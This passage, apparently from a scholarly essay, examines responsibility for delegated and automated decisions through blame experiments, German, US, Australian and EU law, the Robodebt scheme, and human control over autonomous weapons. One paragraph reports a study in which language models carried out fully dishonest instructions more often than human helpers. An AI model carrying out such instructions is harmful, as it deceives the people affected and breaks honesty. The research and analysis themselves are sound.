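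Danaher considers the objection that a lottery would do just as well, since dice don't suffer either. He agrees that lotteries are sometimes best but thinks many public decisions need somebody or something to weigh the considerations first. A health service dividing its budget among hundreds of treatments wouldn't want to draw lots.

Another objection is that machines may make tragic choices harder to bear, because somebody has to write the trade-offs into the program, where everyone can see them. Researchers who studied programs for predicting reoffending found that several reasonable standards of fairness can't all be met at once. Judges can leave this conflict vague in their own minds. Danaher replies that engineers can build systems that are just as vague, by training a program to reach verdicts without making it clear how it weighs each factor. He thinks this may be an advantage in tragic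 cases.

That reply is hard to accept from Tom's point of view. Danaher's argument assumes that Tom still has a claim after Clara gets the bed. If the doctor feels no regret because a program made the choice, she may only have stopped noticing that claim, which looks a lot like the illusion Danaher criticises. Danaher could answer that she can be sorry for Tom, as she might be after an earthquake, without thinking that she wronged him. This is a good answer about the doctor's feelings, but Tom is facing ten years of pain and would like to know why. If the program is opaque, the doctor can tell him only that it chose Clara.

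### Experiments on blame and delegation

Danaher wants people to stop blaming those who delegate decisions, and to some extent they may have stopped already. When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, its rival Lufthansa blamed its own automated booking system for a sharp rise in fares. The head of Germany's competition authority answered that companies can't hide behind algorithms.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether they can. In 2019 they had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles each. Each participant then decided whether another person's pay would depend on the participant's own answers or on somebody else's. Half could delegate to another participant, and half to a program that Feier and colleagues had designed to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. Finally, the participants could add up to €4 to the pay of the person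 who had made this decision for them, or take up to €4 away. They set an amount for every possible case before they learned what had happened. The average rewards were:

| Outcome and available helper | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Success, another person | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Success, a program | €2.38 | €2.70 |
| Failure, another person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Failure, a program | €0.85 | €1.30 |

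Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant (p = 0.041). People whose program failed got 45 cents more than people who failed by themselves, while delegating to a person who failed made hardly any difference. Feier and colleagues concluded that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

The evidence for this is thin. Feier's study tested each row separately and did not report a test of whether the 45 cents for programs differed from the 10 cents for people. Delegating to a program also earned 32 cents more when it succeeded, so the participants may just have liked the use of a program. The experiment measured how others treated the delegators, not whether the delegators felt less guilty. An earlier experiment by Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp found no significant difference in reported guilt between people who shared a decision with a machine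 and people who shared it with another person. The participants in Feier's study don't seem to have expected any leniency for using a program, since 56 per cent delegated to the program and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

People who share control with a machine may fare worse. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three online studies in the United States about crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In the first, 786 people read about cars with a main driver and a backup driver meant to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. They rated how much each driver was to blame, and how far each had caused the death, on a 100-point scale.

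When only the backup driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, the blame score was about the same for a human backup (87) as for a machine (84). When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, a human main driver scored 78 and the machine backing him up scored 53. With the roles reversed, the machine scored 57 and the human backup 73. When both drivers were machines, they scored about 68 each. So when both drivers made a mistake, a machine was blamed less if the other driver was human. This difference disappeared in another of the studies, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

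Awad and colleagues compare their results with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor the driver braked for a lorry. A rumour soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash.

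The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Feier's delegators handed over the whole task, while the human drivers were still supposed to be watching the road. People may be blamed less when they hand over a task completely and more when they stay on to supervise it. If so, an office that keeps Owen to sign the program's verdicts would give the public someone to blame but leave him little to decide. But these studies are old, and people have since had far more experience with automated systems.

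People also seem quite willing to judge machines themselves. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 Americans about a farm manager called Jarvis who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot, depending on the version, but this made no significant overall difference to how wrong people thought the action was. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more. If people are ready to condemn a robot, many of them may not notice that nobody is responsible. Their readiness to condemn the robot doesn't make it a fitting target of blame, and might help whoever bought it avoid blame.

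The most worrying evidence about delegation concerns how people behave when they delegate, rather than how others judge them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people report a die roll and earn more for higher numbers. When people reported the number themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report it, and either gave it explicit rules, chose the examples it would learn from, or only set a general goal between accuracy and profit. Among those who only set a goal, 12 to 16 per cent were honest.

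People cheated more when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it to. Few people want to write "if the die shows two, report six", but turning a dial towards profit feels less like lying. This is an example of what von Foerster described, a way of avoiding responsibility for a choice. The effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, so a preference for machines among dishonest people can't fully explain it.

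In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human helper or a language model. They didn't always ask the models to cheat more, but Köbis and colleagues found that the models were far more likely than the human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, which would help when people openly ask for a lie, though perhaps less when they only turn the dial.

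Reporting a die roll is about as fully determined by a rule as a decision can be, and hardly anyone earns praise for doing it correctly. If step 4 were true of any decision, it would be true of this one. Yet people who would have honestly reported a two arranged for a machine to report a six, and they deserve blame for it.

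## How the law separates fixed decisions from discretionary ones

Some lawmakers have distinguished fixed decisions from discretionary ones, much as the argument from necessity does. They did so to settle which decisions an authority may automate or a court may order, but the distinction is harder to apply than it looks.

### Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act

Since 1 January 2017, as Ludwigs and Velling explain, German authorities have been able to leave some decisions entirely to machines. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act fully automatically if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is a binding official decision in a particular case, such as a building permit.

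An official has a margin of assessment when she must judge whether a condition holds and the courts will largely accept her answer. Examiners, for example, have one when they mark an essay. A German court will check whether they followed the procedure and ignored irrelevant matters, but it won't simply mark the essay again.

Even when the answer is fixed, an authority can automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it. Lawmakers have allowed this for the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, the regional broadcaster may issue fee notices automatically, again only where it has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

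The pension case easily satisfies the condition about discretion, but German pensions belong to social law, which has its own rule. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that tax law and social law allow fully automated decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. She adds that the authorities have discretion over whether to automate. So even when the regulations fix what the man should get, somebody uses discretion in deciding to let a machine work it out, much as Derrida said of the decision to calculate.

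An official might need to step in if the man's record is missing six years because an employer misspelled his name. He could write to the office about this, but a program that reads only the contribution record would not take in his letter. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copies section 35a into state law and adds that an authority using automatic systems must consider relevant facts the person reports that the automatic procedure would miss.

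Section 35a would prevent a machine from deciding the hardship case, because the official *may* waive the debt, and "may" gives her discretion. If the regulation were rewritten so that she *must* waive the debt when repayment would cause hardship, she would have no discretion. She would probably have no margin of assessment either, since German courts normally assume that a vague legal term has one correct application in each case and check for themselves whether the authority found it. Section 35a would then allow lawmakers to permit automation. Yet the official would find it just as hard to make up her mind about the savings, the sick son and the job that may not last the winter.

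The German line therefore depends partly on whether the authority or the court has the last word, which is a different question from whether reaching the answer takes judgment. The line also doesn't support step 2 of the argument from necessity, that necessity fixes any choice a machine could make, because lawmakers would not have needed to keep discretionary decisions from machines if machines couldn't make them.

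### Ministerial and discretionary acts in the United States

American courts drew a similar line much earlier, to settle when a judge may order an official to act. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), William Marbury wanted the document that would make him a justice of the peace. The outgoing president had signed it, but the new Secretary of State wouldn't hand it over. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the law had left the Secretary no choice about this, and that a court could in principle order an official to perform such a duty. (Marbury still lost, because the Supreme Court decided that his case had started in the wrong court.)

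Lawyers call a duty of this kind ministerial, from an old sense of "minister" meaning "servant". In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the Supreme Court described it as a simple, definite duty in which "nothing is left to discretion". If an American official failed to act on either file, a court could order her to grant the pension, but it could usually order her only to decide the hardship case, not tell her what to decide.

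Under the same definition, a ministerial duty arises when its conditions are "admitted or proved to exist", so a rule can fix the answer only once somebody has established the facts. The official's duty to pay the man with the missing contributions may be definite, but she has to find the missing years before she can know she has that duty. A machine that assumes the facts instead of establishing them can apply a definite rule correctly and still get thousands of cases wrong.

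### Robodebt

The Australian government did almost exactly this between 2015 and 2019, with a scheme Australians called Robodebt. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights of the year.

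Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and the two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights and earns 26,000 dollars. She is out of work for the other 13 and claims benefits then:

- Her real earnings are 26,000 ÷ 13 = 2,000 dollars in each fortnight she works, and nothing in the rest.
- Averaging gives 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

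For example, suppose a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned. When she was out of work, she received the 600 dollars she was entitled to. But somebody earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight would be entitled to only 600 − 500 = 100 dollars. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of 500 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for 6,500 dollars, although she owes nothing.

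The sums are correct, but the assumption that she earned the same amount all year is wrong. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that this is unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time jobs. The problem was especially bad for students, because the Australian tax year doesn't match the academic year. A student who lived on benefits until November and started a proper job in January would have had benefits and wages in the same tax year.

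Mortgage Business reports that the Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement with the victims the next year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

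A defender of the argument from necessity can fairly say that Robodebt isn't a counterexample, because a machine "could make" a decision only if it reliably reaches an acceptable verdict, and this one didn't. But from inside the department, it looked as if it did. The law required an answer based on what people had actually earned in each fortnight. The program produced a different answer, but anyone who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. A person has to check whether the program's rule matches the law and whether its assumptions match people's lives, and no program can do this just by applying its rule more carefully.

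Section 35a might not have helped much. Calculating a debt involves no discretion, so the scheme could have met that requirement. The requirement for a legal provision looks more useful, because the government would have had to ask parliament for permission, and somebody might then have asked why the program didn't match the law on earnings.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). According to Community Legal Centres Australia, a tribunal had struck down the use of averaging in many individual cases. These rulings helped the people who appealed, but the scheme kept sending the same kind of bill to everyone else.

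Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She blamed people rather than the software. She found that the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why his department had stopped saying that the scheme needed a change in the law. He rejected this finding. She also found that the head of the Department of Human Services did nothing of substance when she learned of information that exposed the scheme's illegality. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended referring some people for civil action or criminal prosecution.

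The fault lay in dividing by 26, and the people in charge could have discovered it by asking a student when she had worked. Nobody needed to predict how a learning machine would behave, so it would be hard to call this a responsibility gap. The people in charge were responsible for adopting the rule, even though the rule then determined every bill.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

Courts have also had to rule on whether a machine's output counts as a decision at all. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), about a third of a million dollars depended on the answer for the taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich.

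Pintarich hadn't filed his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the tax office sent him an account for $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The office could do this if, for example, special circumstances made it fair and reasonable, so the decision was discretionary, much like the one in the hardship case. An officer, Ian Celantano, spoke to Pintarich and the accountant, then typed some details into a computer template. The system produced a letter and sent it without Celantano reading it first.

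According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, including an estimated amount of interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later refused to cancel the rest of the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already decided the matter in the letter and couldn't decide it again.

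Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle everything. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano hadn't reached any conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much, and he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. So nobody had made the decision the letter seemed to announce, and Pintarich lost. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a case was unlikely to arise very often.

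Kerr, the third judge, read the letter the same way and disagreed only about whether the office had made a decision. He thought the usual picture, in which a person reaches a conclusion and then announces it, was quickly becoming "an artefact of the past". Government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and some Australian statutes expressly treated a computer's decision as the agency's own. He proposed that courts look instead at the circumstances, asking whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but a letter from the tax office about a taxpayer's debt would pass.

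Kerr compared the case to one in which Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake and signed it unread. Nobody would say that such a letter contained no decision. He pointed out that a court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. There are procedures for correcting mistakes, and he thought that letting officials disown a decision by saying they had been thinking something else would undermine administrative law.

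The majority's requirement resembles the rival view that a machine carrying out a procedure doesn't judge, but here it favoured the office that had sent the letter. If a decision needs a mind and the office uses a template instead, the citizen may be left with a letter that binds nobody. The majority presented the need for a mental process only as a general description that might not suit every issue, and a statute can always provide otherwise.

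Kerr's view seems better for anyone who has to rely on official letters. It holds that a letter can be a legal decision even if nobody exercised judgment in making it. Accepting this doesn't require believing that machines think, or that Celantano deserved credit for a generous waiver he never meant to grant. Whether the decision has merit is then a separate question from whether the office is bound by the letter.

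### When a score is already the decision

In 2023, the European Union's top court, the CJEU, ruled on a related problem and took a position closer to Kerr. The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented.

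When the exception for contracts or consent applies, the person has at least the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards.

Article 22 applies whether or not a decision involves discretion. The pension case and the hardship case both need an exception if no person takes part, because both decisions matter a great deal to somebody. Even a decision with a fixed answer needs safeguards, which makes sense, since a program can be wrong about a man's age as well as about a woman's hardship.

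The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When she asked what it knew about her, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

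The judges asked whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it significantly affected the woman. They thought "decision" was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants whose scores were too low. So the score was itself a decision if the lender drew strongly on it, and it was then unlawful unless an exception applied. The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition, which holds even if the person never invokes it.

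The judges worried that if the law treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to give an explanation but couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The woman could then never learn why she had been refused. By treating the score as a decision, the judges put the duty to explain on the company that could do it.

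The two courts drew opposite consequences from a lack of human thought. Pintarich lost in Australia because no official had thought about his interest, while in the EU the same lack brings a decision under Article 22. The laws and disputes differed, so the judgments don't strictly contradict each other, but the CJEU's approach suits the benefits office much better. If Owen signs whatever the program recommends, his signature adds about as little as a bank clerk's did when an applicant's score was too low for a loan, and it would be strange if signing freed the office from explaining the recommendation.

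The judgment leaves it unclear what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank that rejects 98 per cent of people with low scores surely does so, but one that rejects 60 per cent of them after properly considering their income may not. The answer depends partly on how clerks behave, and lenders have an obvious interest in describing them as thoughtful.

### The European Union and Britain at the end of 2026

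In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would list the cases in which organisations may use fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. An organisation could also rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

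The member states seem to have been less keen. They negotiate through the Council of the EU, whose presidency circulated a new draft in February 2026, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). A draft from these talks appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a November account of that position, doesn't list Article 22 among the main changes to the GDPR.

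None of this is law yet. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides reach a deal, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

Britain has already made such a change. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now generally make a significant decision by machine alone, as long as it tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and gives them access to a human who can intervene.

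The law still sets stricter limits for sensitive data, including data about health. An organisation may not leave a significant decision entirely to a machine if the decision is based even partly on such data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a further condition is met. A benefits office would probably have to show that the law required or authorised the decision and that there was a substantial public interest in using the data.

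These limits apply to the hardship case because the woman's son is ill, and information about his illness is health data. If he were well and her only troubles were her small savings and uncertain job, the office could automate the decision under the ordinary safeguards, even though the regulations would still leave "hardship" undefined and the official would still have discretion. The British rules therefore treat the two original files differently only when one of them involves health data.

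How much a human contributed also matters in British law. A decision is "based solely on automated processing" if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Owen's signature presumably doesn't count as meaningful involvement, but phoning the woman to check where her son lives clearly would. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers may, with parliament's approval, set out in regulations which kinds of case count. The data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

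The Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence" it, so Owen's decisions would not count as entirely automated even if he never read a file.

### Who answers for a fixed decision

Under all of these laws, an authority must still answer for a decision that a rule fixed. American law on compensation comes close to the reverse: in many states, people can sue an official personally over a ministerial act but not over a discretionary one done in good faith. The federal government has a similar protection for discretionary decisions that involve policy.

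In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine claimed that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. The government argued that licensing was discretionary. The Supreme Court held unanimously that when a rule prescribes exactly what an employee must do, the employee has no discretion for the law to protect, so the family could pursue the claim.

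The reasoning is almost the opposite of the argument from necessity. Judges don't want to second-guess an official who had to weigh one policy against another, since reasonable people might have chosen differently. An official who didn't take the only lawful course can't use that defense. By this standard, the official in the benefits office faces more legal risk for refusing the pension than for refusing the waiver.

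A defender of the argument can reply that it concerned praise and blame, while these laws mostly concern accountability. That is right, but it gives up the argument's practical use. After Robodebt, a minister who hopes to automate pensions because she thinks nobody answers for a fixed decision should know that she will still have to answer for it.

The law helps much less with questions of merit. A court can order the office to grant the pension and pay the arrears, but it cannot order anyone to thank the official who spent two lunch breaks finding the missing years.

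## Human control over the use of force

British rules on automated decisions don't apply to a decision that has "meaningful human involvement". Before that phrase became law, campaigners and diplomats had spent more than a decade arguing over a similar one for weapons, "meaningful human control", which means that people control a machine closely enough to be responsible for what it does. Those who want judgment to stay human press the point hardest for weapons, because a killing can't be undone the way wrongly collected money can be repaid.

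*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the demand for meaningful human control over such weapons in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later explained the two ideas behind this demand. The first is that hardly anyone accepts a weapon that applies force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts her to, without really understanding what is happening, doesn't meaningfully control the weapon.

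The phrase caught on partly because nobody had to say exactly what "meaningful" meant.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what "meaningful human control" meant. They built on the work of Fischer and Ravizza, who wanted to explain how somebody like Frankfurt's Jones could be responsible for an act he couldn't have avoided. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, Sally turns right in a driving-school car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have turned the car right himself. She couldn't have made the car go another way, but she did steer it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, which a person has when her act comes from a process that responds to reasons and is her own.

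Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both parts to machines. By "system" they mean the people and procedures around a machine as well as the machine itself. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** What the system does traces back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and knows that others may fairly hold her responsible for it.

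A system can meet either the tracking condition or the tracing condition without meeting the other. An anti-tank mine will destroy an enemy tank, but it will also destroy a school bus of the same weight, so it fails the tracking condition even on a day when only tanks pass. It still meets the tracing condition, because the soldier who buried it knows what mines do and the explosion traces back to him. If an army buys a drone that distinguishes tanks from buses extremely well, but nobody who builds or launches it understands when it will fail, the drone may track the right reasons and still fail the tracing condition.

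Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A weapon could hunt submarines for a week without contacting anyone and still be under meaningful human control, while a weapon that needs permission for every shot might not be. This makes the account too permissive for many campaigners, but it is also too demanding for many armies. An engineer may understand the software but know nothing about the village where the army will use it, while the commander knows only the village. Involving both of them doesn't satisfy the tracing condition unless one learns enough from the other.

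The account is less clear about whose reasons count. A perfectly obedient weapon used by a murderous commander responds very well to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require moral reasons, which excludes his. But then his weapon seems to be outside human control during a massacre he planned in detail, which is strange because everybody would blame him for it. It is probably better to treat tracking as a test of whether a weapon is fit to use, and to rely mainly on tracing to assign blame.

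### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, and officers said the main check was whether the target was a man. They understood the program to be wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently.

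Whatever happened in Gaza, an operator, say Nina, could work in this way. Her screen shows 120 suggested targets in a shift, and she spends twenty seconds on each, or forty minutes in total. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, twelve of the 120 people aren't militants. She rejects three of them because she notices they are women. She approves the other 117 people, of whom nine, or one in thirteen, aren't militants.

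Applying the tracking condition means asking what would have changed the outcome. Suppose one of the nine is a baker who bought his phone from a militant. Nina can't find this out in twenty seconds, so the strike goes ahead. If the baker had been a woman, Nina would have stopped it. Together, the program and Nina do respond to whether somebody is a militant, since most of the suggestions are correct, but nearly all of that responsiveness comes from the program. Tracking therefore comes in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no numerical threshold for a system to pass.

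Nina does somewhat better on tracing. She knows that a strike kills people and that others may blame her for approving it. But she doesn't know why the program picked the baker or what mistakes it tends to make. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Nina knows more than that because she has a name and an address, but she can't tell from them whether the man is a fighter. The officer who tested the program and set the pace of her shift may satisfy the tracing condition much better than she does.

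In Moor's narrow sense, Nina has made 120 decisions, because she selected "approve" or "reject" each time. In his broad sense, she has decided very little, because she hardly weighed anything first. Her speed only partly explains this, since she also had almost nothing to notice in her twenty seconds. A gunner on a warship may have ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft is attacking, and Petrov had only minutes to judge his missile alarm. Good training can prepare a person to notice the one thing that matters in ten seconds.

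Nina can still deserve blame. She can't tell which nine approvals are wrong, but if she knows the program's record, she knows there will be about nine. A pharmacist who knew that one bottle in thirteen held the wrong pills couldn't excuse herself by saying each bottle had looked fine. If Nina's commander would court-martial her for slowing down, she is closer to Aristotle's captain in the storm, and much of the blame belongs to the commander. If nobody told her the error rate and she had no reason to suspect it, she may deserve very little blame.

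It is much harder for Nina to earn praise by approving names. Even if the 108 correct approvals were all lawful and necessary, she did almost nothing to make them correct. She could earn praise by stopping at the fortieth name because the address looks like a clinic, and insisting on another hour while a major shouts at her. A program might also have flagged the clinic, but it wouldn't have had to stand up to the major.

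This counts against the argument from necessity, since Nina can be to blame for choices that a machine could make and nearly did make. It is also awkward for the rival view, because an army can keep a person in the process, and point to her when asked, without her exercising any judgment.

### Why armies might want Nina there anyway

Elish's account of "moral crumple zones" suggests an unflattering reason to keep a person in Nina's role. She argues that in a complicated automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

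One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water. A light on the control panel had gone off when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts concentrated on their mistakes, but a presidential commission later also criticised their training and the design of the control room.

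Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. They had hardly ever done so at that height because the autopilot normally flew the aircraft there, and now they had to do it in an emergency.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's operators accepted the classification. A panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust it. It would be unfair to train operators to trust a machine and then treat their trust as the cause of the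 deaths.

Operators are sometimes at fault. One of the Air France pilots kept pulling the nose up while the aircraft was stalling, a mistake pilots learn to avoid early on. The tracing condition helps to distinguish operators who deserve blame from those who serve as crumple zones, blamed only because they were the last to touch a button. It is fair to blame an operator who understood the system and had time to use that understanding but ignored it.

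### Two popes

The Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) gives the full text of Pope Francis's speech at the G7 summit on 14 June 2024. Francis said that a machine can make a technical choice among several possibilities by applying set criteria or drawing statistical inferences, but that people can also decide. He said that deciding requires a practical evaluation, and he connected it with *phronesis*, the Greek word for practical wisdom. He thought that people must always make the decisions, even urgent ones, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over what programs choose.

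In Francis's terms, Nina mostly chooses. He gave a civilian example of the same danger, a program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, to help a judge decide whether he can serve his sentence at home. Francis worried that the program might in practice make the final decision, and said that it can't account for people's ability to surprise us.

Francis called on governments to eventually ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions could permit a machine to choose a human target if it tracked the right reasons and somebody understood it well enough, but Francis wouldn't permit it. He also said that neither users nor programmers would fully control even the good uses of advanced AI, which, if true, makes the tracing condition harder to meet.

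It is less obvious what dignity adds for the person who dies. A soldier killed by a shell that nobody aimed at him in particular hasn't been recognized much as a person either. Francis could answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike the shell, sorts the soldier into a category and kills him for belonging to it. That difference is real, but a tired human sniper may sort people in much the same way.

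His successor, Leo XIV, devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers and capital that began modern Catholic social teaching. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that by November, Leo was among those treating AI weapons as an existential issue and urging governments to act before the weapons became too common to regulate easily.

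### A political theorist and a Ranger

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) argues that much of the debate has wrongly focused on how to build responsibility into a weapon's design or make the weapon comply with the laws of war, although what is lawful isn't always ethical. She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering to other people, which requires treating the people affected by force as human beings, not as data points.

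A word's origin can't settle what responsibility is. Most of us think the bomber crews of the Second World War were responsible for what they did, though they didn't answer to anybody in the streets below them either. But Schwarz's description fits what is missing from Nina's shift, in which the baker appears as a line on a screen for twenty seconds. It also counts against turning tracking and tracing into a checklist for engineers, since a weapon could pass every item without anyone involved thinking about the baker.

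Ray Ramos (2026) has a more practical reason for keeping people in charge. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, he describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

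He accepts that a system that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He objects to letting them decide in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from context. In his view, AI computes probabilities and doesn't judge, and more data won't change that.

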